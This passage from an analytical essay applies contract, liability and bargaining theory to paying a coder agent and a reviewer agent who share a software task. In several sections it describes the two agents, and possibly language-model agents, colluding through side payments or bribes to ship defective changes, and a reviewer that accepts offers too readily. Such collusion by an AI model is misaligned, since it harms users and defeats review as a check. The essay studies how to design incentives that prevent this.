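These contracts work only if agents are risk-averse enough or have enough wealth to lose. His model also leaves out luck, so a team that works properly never faces the lottery. But one software change in five is defective even when both agents take ideal care, so careful agents would face the lottery regularly if every defect triggered it.

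Measuring the result in several ways can also help, because poor testing and poor review can leave different patterns of damage. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, balanced payments can almost always produce the best outcome if the output has enough separate dimensions. Two agents who each choose one level of effort need at least three dimensions, such as the number of defects, the hours users lose and the delay before release. Three or more such agents need only two.

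### Paying each agent the whole gain

Holmstrom's solution was to give up budget balance. In the example, each agent could receive all of S − E and pay a fixed fee. A unit of soundness is then worth 5 to both the coder and the reviewer, and each chooses e = 0.1. At p = 0.8 each receives 1.0, but only 1.0 is available in total, so the fees must cover the other 1.0. If each agent pays half of that, it keeps 0.5, or 0.25 after the cost of its time.

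The fee must not depend on whether the agent accepts a job. If each agent paid 0.5 only when it accepted a job, it would refuse every finished change with a soundness below 0.70. At soundness 0.65, the change is worth shipping, but each agent would receive 0.25 and pay 0.5. A monthly fee for using the platform avoids this, because the agent owes it whichever jobs it takes. An agent that expects little good work that month may still not join.

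The fee also cannot depend on the result. If each agent paid half of the actual value of S − E, it would keep only half of any improvement, as it did under the equal split.

Border describes another version, in which each agent receives a bonus if the team reaches the ideal result and nothing otherwise. If the bonus is 0.4 and the target is total welfare of 1.0 per change, an agent that does its part spends 0.25 and keeps 0.15, while one that slacks gets nothing. However, if the reviewer does nothing, the coder would have to spend 1.0, more than the bonus, to reach the target alone, so both doing nothing is also an equilibrium. Rasmusen adds that a team that has just missed its target would like to cancel the contract and share what it has made, so the scheme needs an outsider with a claim to the money.

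Roels, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Frontiers in Operations*, call such an outsider a "budget breaker", a third party who can collect the surplus without contributing to the work. The difficulty is that this party gains when the work is bad. In the fixed-fee version, the collector receives 1.0 in fees and has to pay out 5p − 3 more than the work produces. Its profit is therefore

1 − (5p − 3) = 4 − 5p.

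For a single change, the collector loses 1 if the change is good and gains 4 if it is defective. The collector's expected gain is therefore zero when soundness, the probability that the change is good, is 0.8, and 0.5 when soundness is 0.7.

Suppose the collector secretly offers the coder 0.3 to skip the tests. Soundness drops from 0.8 to 0.7, and each agent's receipts fall by 0.5. The coder saves 0.25 in time and takes the bribe, so it gains 0.05 overall. The collector gains 0.5 and pays 0.3, which leaves it 0.2 better off. The reviewer loses 0.5 even though it did its job.

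Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, argued that firms more often monitor their workers than adopt such schemes, even though the schemes would save the cost of supervision, because the third party that collects the money is tempted to cheat. Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, worked out when the collector can cheat and designed a payment scheme for it that removes the incentive. A collector is also safer if it cannot influence the work or approach the agents, which is a reason to send the money to a public treasury rather than to the platform that assigns the jobs.

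Holmstrom concluded that firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers have an advantage over partnerships that divide everything among the members. An outside owner can keep the money that the partners would otherwise have to share.

### Paying for an agent's own contribution

A fixed fee is a special case of a Groves payment, named after Theodore Groves. In a Groves payment, the agent receives the value of the joint result to everyone else, minus an amount that may depend on what the others do but not on what the agent does. The agent cannot affect the amount subtracted, so it does best by raising the total value to everyone, including itself.

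A common choice is to subtract what the others would have had without the agent's effort. The agent then earns its marginal contribution, the amount it adds to the total. In the example, total welfare would fall from 1.0 to 0.5 if the coder skipped the tests, so the coder receives 0.5 before the cost of its time. The reviewer receives 0.5 for the same reason.

The payments here add up to exactly 1.0 because the two improvements are independent, but improvements usually depend on each other. Suppose users avoid a loss of 2 only if the coder runs a test and the reviewer checks the output. If either step is missing, the loss occurs, so each agent's contribution is 2 and the payments total 4 for a gain of 2. If instead either step were enough and both agents did theirs, each contribution would be zero, because the other agent's step would have prevented the loss anyway.

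With two agents, Groves payments can balance only if the total, X, splits into a part due to the coder alone and a part due to the reviewer alone. A Groves payment leaves the coder with X plus a term that depends only on the reviewer's care, and the reviewer with X plus a term that depends only on the coder's care. For balance, these amounts must add up to X, so X must equal minus the sum of the two terms.

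Machine-learning designers use the same idea when they train several agents on a shared task. Foerster and colleagues introduced one such method, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, in 2018. A central program estimates how good the agents' joint action was, then compares that estimate with its estimates for the other actions one agent could have taken while the rest acted as they did. The difference becomes that agent's training signal.

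Such a signal is only a number in a training procedure, so the signals to different agents don't have to add up to a fixed total. Nobody has to finance the excess, and nobody profits when the agents do badly. Holmstrom's theorem is therefore a serious obstacle for agents that share real money, but much less of one for agents in training. The hard part in training is estimating what would have happened if one agent had acted differently.

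Grassi (2026), in *Mechanism-Based Intelligence*, proposes to calculate each agent's effect directly. A planner writes the system's loss as a smooth function of what all the agents do. Backpropagation, the method used to train neural networks, then computes how a small change in each agent's action would change the loss, and that amount becomes the agent's price. Each agent subtracts its own costs, which the planner doesn't need to know. Grassi shows that the only equilibrium is the best outcome if the planner knows the loss function and the function satisfies certain conditions on its shape. The payments do not balance. The assumptions are also hard to meet in the case of the coder and the reviewer, because few planners could write the users' losses as a known, smooth function of a reviewer's comments.

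The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, instead always divides the total exactly. Each agent's share is the amount the total changes when that agent is added, averaged over every order in which the agents could be added one at a time.

Suppose a defect reaches users only if the coder's tests and the reviewer both miss it. If only one agent could make mistakes, the other would catch the defect and there would be no harm. Whichever agent comes second in the order in which agents are added therefore adds all of the harm. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each is charged half of the harm. If the coder halves the chance that the tests miss a defect, the expected harm also halves, but the coder receives only half of that benefit.

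The Shapley value gives agents the full incentive to take care when their mistakes cause separate damage, because each is charged for all of its own damage and there is no joint harm to divide. When their failures combine, the charges may be fair, but two equally responsible agents each have only half the full incentive.

### Observing each agent's care

Balanced payments can achieve much more if someone can see what each agent does. Suppose the coder and the reviewer still split S − E equally, but the reviewer also pays the coder 2.5 for each unit of soundness added by testing, and the coder pays the reviewer 2.5 for each unit added by review. The budget still balances because these payments only move money between the two. Each agent now gains 5 for each unit it adds, 2.5 from its share of S − E and 2.5 from the other agent.

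*Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies this approach for agents that keep adjusting their actions. A regulator observes all the agents and moves money between them without adding or keeping any. The paper gives conditions under which the regulator can steer the agents to the best outcome that leaves none of them worse off than before. Requiring that no agent loses can rule out the outcome with the highest total welfare. In some of the numerical examples, giving one agent priority made it impossible to benefit anyone.

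Observation costs money, and the observer needs a reason to do it well. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) models a system designer who chooses how many agents to put on a task and how strongly to reward them for measured performance. When conditions change, such as when outcomes become more uncertain, the best team size changes but the best rewards stay the same. This also holds when the designer delegates monitoring to a supervising agent that needs its own incentives. The result suggests adding or removing agents before changing the penalty for a defect. It is a mathematical result about identical agents that respond to rewards, and Ray leaves tests on working systems to later research.

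A court needs less information to apply a negligence rule. The court sets a required level of care and charges the harm to anyone who falls short of it. Suppose the standard is e = 0.1 for both agents, who split the surplus equally. If only one falls short, it pays for all of the users' losses. If both do, they share the cost, and if neither does, the users bear their own losses.

When both agents meet the standard, the coder receives half of the 1.4 surplus and spends 0.25 on testing, which leaves 0.45. If the coder alone skips the tests, soundness is 0.7, and the coder receives 0.55 and pays 0.60, for a loss of 0.05. The best choice below the standard is e = 0.07, which leaves the coder about 0.07. The coder therefore meets the standard, and so does the reviewer.

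Holmstrom's theorem does not apply to negligence because the payments depend on each agent's care as well as on the result. If one agent takes too little care while its partner is careful, that agent is liable for the entire harm, but the users never collect more than once.

The rule works less well for acceptance. Agents that meet the standard pay nothing towards the users' losses, so they would ship any finished change with a soundness above 0.33. Cooter and Porat (2004), in *Total Liability for Excessive Harm*, illustrate the general problem with a factory whose smoke causes 150 of harm. Precautions costing 15 would prevent 30 of it, and a cut in production costing 10 would prevent another 20. An owner who pays for all the harm takes both steps, and the harm falls to 100. Under negligence, the owner takes the precautions but does not cut production, and the harm falls only to 120. For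 software, a court could fix this by treating approval of any change with a soundness below 0.60 as negligent in itself, provided it could estimate soundness after the fact.

Courts must also decide whether an agent's carelessness caused the harm, and the usual test is whether the harm would have happened without it. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* warns that this test can fail when several agents are careless. Suppose the coder and the reviewer each introduce a setting that would by itself erase the users' data. Each can truthfully say that the data would have been lost anyway, so under a strict reading of the test neither would pay.

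### Dividing the bill in court

Strict liability charges agents for the harm they cause, however careful they were. When several agents caused the harm, the law must also set how much the victim may collect from each. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* distinguishes two regimes. Under several-only or proportionate liability, each defendant owes its own share. Under joint and several liability, each defendant is liable for the entire harm, but the victim cannot recover more than that in total.

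Suppose a defect costs the users 2 and the court holds the two agents equally responsible. Under proportionate liability, each pays 1. Under joint and several liability, the users can demand all 2 from the coder, but if the coder can then recover 1 from the reviewer, each still pays 1. As long as both agents can pay, the two rules give them the same incentives, which are too weak. According to a note in Justia's *Injury and Accident Law*, strict liability could give efficient incentives if each party faced 100% of the damages, rather than 100% for both combined.

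The regimes differ when one agent can't pay its full share. If the coder has only 0.4, it stands to lose 0.4 under either regime. Under proportionate liability, the users recover 1.4. Under joint and several liability, the reviewer has to pay the 1.6 that the coder can't, so it has more reason to review thoroughly and to avoid partners without money. But its acceptance threshold also rises from 0.60 to 0.68, so it turns down some changes that are worth shipping.

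Kornhauser and Revesz concluded in *Joint Tortfeasors* (2000) that neither regime is always better at deterring harm, and that the comparison depends on how much the defendants can pay. Their earlier article, *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (1989), analysed ways of dividing damages under negligence and under strict liability separately. The distinction matters because under negligence an agent who takes the required care owes no damages, so the way the court would have divided them has no effect on that agent.

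Sharing liability can also lead to too much care. In *Shared Liability and Excessive Care*, Guttel, Procaccia and Winter consider two factories beside a lake. Each can install a filter for 6, and contamination would cost 10. Suppose first that the lake is contaminated only if both factories pollute. One filter would prevent contamination and is worth buying, but each factory would rather risk paying 5, its share of the harm, than spend 6, so neither buys one.

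Now suppose pollution from a single factory is enough to contaminate the lake. Preventing the harm of 10 then takes both filters, which cost 12 in total. If neither factory installs a filter, each expects to pay 5 and has no reason to spend 6 on one. But if one installs a filter, the other becomes liable for the whole 10 and prefers to spend 6. So it is also an equilibrium for both to install filters, even though they cost 2 more than the harm they prevent.

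If the filters cost 4 and 8 instead, the waste is certain under strict liability. The factory with the cheaper filter always buys it, and the other then spends 8 to avoid paying 10. Dividing the bill differently would not help, because a factory with a filter pays none of it. Guttel and colleagues propose a defence for an injurer whose precaution became worthwhile only because others had taken too much care.

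The coder and the reviewer could be in either position. If testing and review catch the same defects, each agent can rely on the other and do too little. If the change is safe only when both do their part, one agent's thoroughness can leave the other liable for all of the harm.

### Charging every agent the total

Cooter and Porat propose charging each party for all of the harm above a target, so that each has the full incentive to take care. The proposal is for cases where an agency can measure the total pollution in a river but not what each factory adds. In their example, five factories emit a total of 600 units, and the agency sets a target of 500. Each factory is liable for the full excess of 100 units, so if emissions stayed the same, the agency would collect payment for 500 units.

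In a version with five identical factories, each can spend 25 to reduce the harm by 50. Under proportionate liability, doing so lowers a factory's bill by only a fifth of 50, or 10, so it does nothing. If each factory is instead liable for the whole excess over the target, the reduction lowers its bill by 50, so it spends the 25. If all five do this, the harm falls to the target and none of them owes damages.

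Charging each factory for the whole harm, without a target, would create the same incentive to cut pollution. But with five factories, each would owe 500 after causing only 100 of the harm, and too few would stay in business. With the target, each pays nothing for the 100 it still causes, so somewhat too many factories open. Cooter and Porat would correct this with a tax of 100 on each factory, regardless of how much it produces. Like the platform fee in the fixed-fee scheme, the tax affects who enters but not how carefully they work afterwards.

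This proposal would solve only part of the problem for the coder and the reviewer. Suppose they ship 1,000 changes a year. With ideal care, 200 are defective and the users lose 400, which is the target. Each agent pays for all losses above the target, so it gains the full 2 that a unit of soundness saves the users. But it still receives only half of the surplus, which adds 1.5 instead of 3. Its total incentive is 3.5 out of 5, so it stops at e = 0.07. Soundness is then 0.74, the users lose 520, and each agent owes the excess of 120. The agents would reach the target only if each also received the whole surplus. Cooter and Porat's factories don't have this problem, because each keeps its own profits.

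The scheme is sensitive to errors in the target. If the agency sets the target too high, agents stop taking care once they reach it, and if it sets the target too low, careful agents still owe money. In another of Cooter and Porat's examples, the ideal harm from five polluters is 500, but the agency sets the target at 400, so each polluter owes 100. The polluters could save 500 in total payments by agreeing to cut harm by another 100, which could make the cut worthwhile to them even if it cost far more than the harm it prevented. Errors that average out to zero do not distort the choices of polluters that are indifferent to risk.

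If five polluters are each charged for all the harm above the target, each unit of that harm brings in five units of revenue. An agency that keeps the money would therefore have a reason to set the target too low.

### American auditors after 1995

American securities law is a rare case in which a large group of professionals moved from joint and several liability towards proportionate liability. When a company collapses after publishing misleading accounts, its investors often sue the auditor, because the company has no money left. Before 1995, an auditor that lost such a case could have to pay for the entire loss. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 limited most defendants' liability to their own share of the responsibility, plus some extra when other defendants could not pay. Defendants who had knowingly broken the law remained jointly and severally liable.

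An auditor that doubts whether a client can survive the next year is supposed to say so in a going-concern opinion. The auditor may lose the client by giving this warning, or be sued for leaving it out. If bearing a smaller share of the harm makes auditors less cautious, we would expect them to give fewer warnings.

However, a drop in warnings after 1995 would not by itself show that dividing the damages caused it. The same Act also made securities suits harder to bring by requiring investors to present strong evidence of fraud at the outset. A 1994 Supreme Court decision had already ended private suits against those who merely assisted a fraud. Auditors therefore faced a smaller chance of being sued as well as a smaller share of the damages.

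Fewer warnings also do not necessarily mean less care, since auditors might only have stopped giving needless ones to companies that went on to survive. A needless warning can do real damage if it frightens off lenders. A fair test of the theory would have to count both the failures that auditors did not warn of and the needless warnings.

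## What does the division of the surplus between agents change?

Most of the examples so far split the surplus evenly, with θ = 0.5. The split affects how carefully each agent works, which changes each will accept, and which agent profits when a bad change ships. The simulation by Aiersilan and Savitt can't show these effects, because θ was 0.5 in all seven scenarios.

### Care and acceptance under an uneven split

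Suppose the coder takes 0.8 of the surplus and each agent bears half of the harm. One more unit of soundness is then worth 3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.5 = 3.4 to the coder and 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.6 to the reviewer. If they split the surplus evenly, it would be worth 2.5 to each. The two values add up to 5 in both cases, so giving the coder a larger share increases testing but reduces review.

Giving the coder a larger share of the surplus and the harm is worthwhile if testing takes less effort than review to raise soundness. Suppose the coder can raise soundness by e with time worth 12.5e², while the same improvement takes the reviewer time worth 50e². If the coder has 0.8 of both the surplus and the harm, the agents secure 84% of the possible gain from care, compared with 75% if they split both evenly. If the same improvement takes equally valuable time from each agent, the even split is best.

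The division of the surplus does affect which changes the agents accept. With θ = 0.8 and harm shares of 0.5, the coder accepts changes with a soundness of at least 0.53, while the reviewer requires at least 0.75. Both have to agree, so nothing below 0.75 ships, although the right threshold is 0.60. The reviewer is too strict because it bears half of the harm but gets only a fifth of the gain.

An agent's threshold depends only on the ratio of its harm share to its surplus share. If the coder bore 0.8 of the harm and the reviewer 0.2, both would have a threshold of 0.60. If neither bore any harm, both would have a threshold of 0.33 however they divided the surplus, because any share of a positive surplus is positive.

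### Side payments

The coder can overcome the reviewer's reluctance with a side payment. At soundness 0.65, with harm shares of 0.5, the coder expects to gain 0.41 and the reviewer to lose 0.16. Any payment between 0.16 and 0.41 leaves both better off, and the change ships. Total welfare rises by 0.25, which equals the pair's combined gain.

If side payments are free, the pair ships a change whenever its combined payoff, S − (ρ₁ + ρ₂)E, is positive. The surplus share then affects who pays whom, but which changes ship depends only on the sum of the harm shares. When those shares sum to 1, the combined payoff equals total welfare and the pair ships from 0.60, as Coase's argument predicts.

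When each agent bears 0.3 of the harm, the pair ships any change with soundness of at least 0.52. At a soundness of 0.55, the coder expects to gain 0.25 and the reviewer expects to lose 0.14, so the reviewer alone would refuse. A side payment of 0.2 from the coder wins the reviewer's approval, and the pair gains 0.11. But the users lose 0.90 and the agents bear only 0.54 of that, so total welfare falls by 0.25.

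| Harm share of each agent (with θ = 0.8) | Coder accepts from | Reviewer accepts from | Pair ships from, with free side payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

Side payments do some good even at harm shares of 0.3, because they let through changes with soundness between 0.60 and 0.67 that the reviewer would have wrongly refused. Across 1,000 hypothetical changes whose soundness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, allowing side payments adds about 43 to the pair's payoffs and leaves the users about 46 worse off, even if the users receive everything the agents pay for harm. With harm shares of 0.5, allowing side payments would add 56 to the pair's payoffs with no net loss to the users.

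Before making it easier for agents to negotiate, a platform should therefore check that their harm shares sum to 1. If the sum is well below 1, a stubborn reviewer may be the users' main protection.

### When the supervisor can be bought

Economists call an agreement like the one at soundness 0.55 collusion. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) analysed collusion in an organization with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. In his main example, the worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and a production engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faults. The owner cannot base pay on the true quality of the pieces.

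If the owner can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, an engineer on a constant wage gains nothing by lying. The owner can then trust the engineer's report and pay the worker less when it shows more faults. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, they can leave faults out of the report and split the extra pay the worker receives. Tirole showed that the engineer's reports then become worthless, and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer.

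This extreme result depends on the owner observing only delivery. If the owner also sees an outcome related to quality, such as customer complaints, the engineer's pay can depend on it. Collusion costs the owner nothing if the result can be measured in money and a supervisor who is indifferent to risk takes all the gains and losses. Similarly, collusion doesn't hurt the users if the coder's and reviewer's shares of the harm sum to 1, because the two can no longer gain at the users' expense.

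Side payments are hard to ban because they are seldom in cash. Tirole's examples include workers who reward a helpful foreman by not striking or complaining, and defence contractors who hire the officials they used to deal with. The contractor can always claim that it hired the official for his talent. Similarly, a coder could repay the reviewer by approving the reviewer's next change without reading it.

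Such favours depend on people expecting to meet again, so Tirole suggested keeping the relationship between supervisor and supervised short, as with outside consultants, civil servants who move between posts, and anonymous journal referees. He also thought collusion helps explain why organizations rely on rigid rules, which leave a supervisor little discretion to trade for favours. His evidence was mostly sociological studies of French workplaces and accounts of American defence procurement. These make it plausible that supervisors side with the people they supervise, but they do not measure how much organizations lose as a result.

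In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, the supervisor misreports the result after inspecting the work. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added deals in which the worker pays the supervisor not to inspect. They found that the owner can ignore this danger if inspection is likely to produce information cheaply.

### A share of the surplus or a fixed fee

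The platform could pay the reviewer a fixed fee, like Tirole's constant wage, instead of a share of the surplus. A reviewer that receives a fifth of the surplus and bears none of the harm earns nothing when it refuses a change, so it approves everything above 0.33. If its fee is the same whatever it decides, it has no reason to misreport, and the platform can ship whatever it rates at 0.60 or above.

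A reviewer paid a fixed fee gains nothing from approving a change, so if it also had to pay a share of the harm from defects, it would refuse every change that carried any risk. Without a harm share, however, it has no reason to read the code closely, because careful reading takes time and the fee is the same either way. Tirole set this problem aside by taking the supervisor's effort as given.

A fixed fee also means that the reviewer loses nothing by approving a change, so almost any bribe is enough. The coder now keeps the whole surplus, so with a harm share of 0.3 it expects to gain 0.38 from a change with soundness 0.55. It would gain from bribing the reviewer to approve changes with soundness as low as 0.44, compared with 0.52 when both agents had a harm share of 0.3. If the coder bore all of the harm, it would have no reason to offer a bribe for a change with soundness below 0.60.

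### Hold-up

Side payments can also weaken care if the agents negotiate them after the coder has done its work. In the earlier case, where the coder has 0.8 of the surplus and each agent bears half of the harm, the reviewer would lose 0.08 on the agreed terms at soundness 0.70, so it can credibly threaten to refuse. The change is worth 0.50 to the pair. If they split this evenly, the coder gets 0.25 instead of the 0.58 it would have received under the original terms.

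A coder that foresees this, and expects soundness to stay below 0.75, gains 2.5 from a unit of soundness instead of 3.4, so it tests less. Economists call this problem hold-up. One party has to invest before bargaining, and the other can then claim part of the return without having contributed to the investment. A generous surplus share encourages care only if the partner can't reopen the terms later.

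The problem gets worse when the agents bear less of the harm. If each bears a 0.3 share, a unit of soundness is worth 4.2 to the pair, so a coder that expects to receive half of that value gains 2.1, or 42% of the right incentive.

The parties could prevent hold-up with a contract that settled everything in advance, but they can rarely foresee every situation. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart started from this problem in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) and defined ownership as the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. When one party buys this right, the other loses it and has less reason to invest.

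Suppose that before a project starts, the coder can build a test environment for 0.6 and the reviewer can write a guide to the code for 0.4. Each investment would add 1 to the project's value. If neither agent can use the project without the other, they split the gains evenly, and each agent receives 0.5 from its own investment. So the reviewer writes the guide, but the coder does not build the test environment.

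If the coder owns the project and could get 0.4 out of each investment even if the reviewer left, the two bargain only over the remaining 0.6. The coder receives 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 from the test environment and builds it. The reviewer receives only 0.3 from the guide and no longer writes it. The net gain falls from 0.6 to 0.4, so coder ownership is a mistake here. It would be better if the test environment were worth much more than the guide. Grossman and Hart's general rule is that one firm should buy another if control improves the buyer's management by more than losing control worsens the seller's.

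In a 1990 follow-up in the same journal, which Moore mentions in *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*, Hart and Moore extended the theory to groups of people who share several assets. Their results depend on which assets each person could still use after falling out with the others.

Remedies for hold-up can conflict with remedies for collusion. Rotating reviewers makes it harder for a coder and a reviewer to exchange favours, but it also gives each reviewer less reason to learn any one coder's project and less to lose by bargaining hard.

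### How people respond to unequal splits

So far, the reviewer has refused only changes that it expected to lose from. People also turn down gains that they consider unfair. In the ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but in typical experiments responders reject about half of the offers below 20% of the sum. Proposers typically offer 40% to 50%.

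A human reviewer might therefore refuse even a very safe change. At soundness 0.9, with θ = 0.8 and harm shares of 0.5, the reviewer would gain 0.24 and the coder 1.26. The reviewer would get 16% of the total, and many people reject shares that low in an ultimatum game.

This kind of refusal doesn't reliably protect users, because it depends on how the pair divides the gain, not on how risky the change is. At soundness 0.55 and harm shares of 0.3, a side payment of 0.195 would leave each agent with 0.055, which is fair between the two of them but leaves users worse off.

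### People and language models as traders

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, studied bargaining among players who did not know what a deal was worth to the others. Groups of three traded coloured chips, and each player started with ten of each colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for each other colour. If one player valued a blue chip at $0.20 and traded it for a green chip from a player who valued it at $0.90, the first would gain $0.30 and the second $0.40.

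Each player proposed three trades, and the other two decided whether to accept. The 216 human participants, recruited online, played 144 games with two, three or four colours. Each participant played two games and was paid the gains from one of them in cash. The researchers then ran the same games with two language models from May 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with a program written for the game that estimated the other players' values and updated the estimates after every acceptance or refusal. Every game was played either by people only or by a single kind of software.

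The special program did best, reaching 74% to 80% of the largest possible joint gain, although the other players often refused its self-interested proposals. In the games with three colours, people reached 59% and language models up to 62%. People tended to propose trades that looked fair, but these were refused more often. GPT-4o made cautious offers that were generous to the other side, and the other copies of the model usually accepted them.

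Although proposing a trade was free, players left at least a fifth of the possible gain unclaimed. One reason is that they did not know each other's valuations, and no bargaining procedure can guarantee the best outcome without that knowledge. The assumption of free side payments is therefore optimistic. With harm shares of 0.3, a real coder and reviewer would probably stop shipping at a soundness between 0.52, the threshold with perfect bargaining, and 0.67, the point where the reviewer would refuse without bargaining.

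A reviewer that accepts most offers would be easy to bribe, but these games are weak evidence that a language model would act this way as a reviewer. The trades harmed nobody outside the group, and no language model played against a person or a tougher program. Both models are also several generations out of date.

### Paying agents by contribution

Bargaining might go better if agents had a common basis for deciding what each deserves. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives language-model agents a procedure for deciding this. Before acting, each agent considers whether its plan would help or harm the others, and asks for or offers payment accordingly. After the task, each agent estimates its Shapley value, which here is its average contribution to the group's reward. The agents then use these estimates to negotiate their final shares.

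In the simplest test, an escape room, one agent has to pay 1 to pull a lever so that the other can leave and collect 10. To split the net gain of 9 evenly, the agent that leaves must pay the other 5.5. Agents running on the model DeepSeek-V3 consistently failed when they could not negotiate, and ordinary negotiation helped only some of the time. With the first half of the procedure they cooperated, but the first agent to reach an agreement often got an outsized share. The full procedure brought their payoffs close to an even split.

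The second test was a game in which four heroes fight a boss. Attacking brought higher immediate rewards than taunting, which blocks 300 points of the boss's damage. Agents using ordinary negotiation therefore neglected taunting, so the team needed more healing. Agents using the full procedure shared the taunting, and the team performed better.

For the software task, Hua and colleagues used ChatDev, a simulated company in which language models play roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. The agents built a body-mass calculator and a painting program. The researchers measured each role's contribution by its lines of code, approved decisions, documents and bug fixes. Because the weights on these items were uncertain, each role's fair reward was a range.

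Seven of the 12 rewards fell within their fair ranges, and some of the misses were large, although Hua and colleagues concluded that the rewards matched the contributions well. On the calculator, the programmer wrote 45 lines of code and fixed three bugs, which put its fair reward between 31% and 47%, but it received 25%. The chief technology officer also received 25%, for two decisions that the measure valued at 5% to 12%. Hua and colleagues also call the rewards "human-assigned", so it is unclear how far they reflect what the agents negotiated. The escape room is better evidence that the procedure works, though it is a much simpler problem.

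None of these measures includes harm to users. A programmer even earns credit for fixing a bug they introduced. The step about helping and harming covers only the other agents, who can ask for payment.

The coder and the reviewer could use the same procedure to agree to ship a bad change. At soundness 0.55 and harm shares of 0.3, shipping is worth 0.11 to them together and requires both, so each has a Shapley value of 0.055. A side payment of 0.195 would divide the gain evenly and settle their bargaining problem, but shipping the change would reduce total welfare by 0.25.

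### Bargaining between agents that are still learning

Coase's argument assumes that the parties know what each outcome is worth to them. In *Learning to Mitigate Externalities*, Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues (2024) asked whether the argument still holds if the parties have to learn this by trial and error. In their model, an upstream player repeatedly chooses an action that affects both its own reward and a downstream player's, as when a factory pollutes a river that another factory uses. Neither player knows the average rewards in advance.

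Without transfers, the upstream player learns which action is best for itself and settles on it. If this is not the best action for the two players together, they lose roughly the same amount of welfare in every round, so the total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Better learning doesn't help, because the upstream player is learning what is best for itself, not for both.

Scheid and colleagues then let the downstream player offer a payment for a particular action. The smallest payment that works is the difference between what the upstream player would earn from its favourite action and what it would earn from the requested one. The downstream player can find this amount by repeatedly halving the range of possible payments. It makes the same offer for many rounds, watches how often the upstream player accepts, then lowers or raises the offer accordingly.

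The test suite from the earlier example costs a coder with no harm share 0.2 more than it brings in and saves the users 0.4. If the users acted as a single downstream player, they could offer 0.5 and then 0.25, both of which the coder accepts, and then 0.125, which it refuses. Further offers would close in on the coder's minimum price of 0.2. Once the downstream player knows the price of each action, it subtracts these prices from its own rewards and uses a standard learning algorithm to choose which action to pay for.

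The average loss per round then shrinks towards zero. For one common learning algorithm, the guaranteed upper bound on this loss shrinks slowly, roughly halving each time the number of rounds grows sixteenfold. Scheid and colleagues simulated two firms with ten possible production levels over five million rounds. Level 5 was best for the upstream firm alone, but level 8 was best for the two firms together, and transfers moved production towards 8.

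The downstream player ends up with nearly all of the gain from the bargain. In the test-suite example, the users pay a little over 0.2 to save 0.4, and the coder is barely better off. A coder that understood this would have a reason to refuse 0.25 at first, to make the users think its price was higher. The result assumes that the upstream player responds reasonably well to each offer as it comes, which rules out such tactics. Helou notes that in related models, the principal's losses grow in proportion to time unless there is some restriction on how the agent responds.

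Scheid and colleagues cite a study of Danish waterworks that could pay farmers to pollute less. Bargaining did not lead to the outcome Coase's theorem predicts, and the study's explanation was strategic behaviour of this kind and unequal information. Scheid and colleagues' model has only two players, and they leave larger groups to later research.

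## When can reputation make up for a harm share that is too small?

An agent that pays for little of the harm it causes may still work carefully to protect its reputation. The smaller its harm share, ρ, the more reputation has to add. In the example, one more unit of soundness is worth 5 to everyone together. With an even split of the surplus, the coder gains 1.5 + 2ρ of this in money, so reputation has to supply the other 3.5 − 2ρ. That is 3.5 if the coder bears none of the harm, and still 1.5 if the coder bears all of it, because half of the surplus goes to the reviewer.

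### A score that counts directly

Suppose a platform raises an agent's score after a good change and lowers it after a defect, and the agent's payoff moves by w times the change in score. At a harm share of 0, suppose the rise adds 1 to the coder's payoff and the fall subtracts 2.5. A good change then raises the coder's payoff by 2, with 1 from the surplus and 1 from its score. A defect lowers it by 3, which is 0.5 plus the 2.5 from its score. Everyone together gains or loses the same amounts, so the coder's payoff equals total welfare, 5p − 3. The coder therefore tests the right amount and ships changes whose soundness is at least 0.60.

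| Harm share (with θ = 0.5) | Reputation value needed per unit of soundness | Value of the score change after a good change | Value of the score change after a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | +1 | −2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | +1 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | +1 | −0.5 |

A score can correct both testing and shipping because the platform sets the reward for a good change separately from the penalty for a defect. No harm share between 0 and 1 could correct both. The platform needs both the reward and the penalty. If it gave nothing for good changes and deducted points worth 3.5 for each defect, a coder with no harm share would test the right amount but ship only at 0.80 or above.

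The reviewer can have the same kind of score because points, unlike money, do not have to balance. But points distort measured welfare. At soundness 0.8, each agent's payoff would be 1.0, so measured welfare would be 2.0 when total welfare is 1.0.

Making an agent value the points is harder. A designer who trains a program can add them to its reward with any weight. An operator who only mentions them in a prompt can't count on any effect, because language models responded so little to promised rewards. For a firm or a freelancer, the value of a score depends on the extra work or higher prices it brings later, so the platform can't choose the weight w directly.

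### Future profit as a deposit

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied when the prospect of repeat business is enough to make a seller keep its promises. Their condition is that a seller who breaks a promise must lose more in future profit than it gains at once. If customers find out only some of the time, the expected loss shrinks in proportion:

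gain from haste ≤ chance of being found out × present value of the lost profit.

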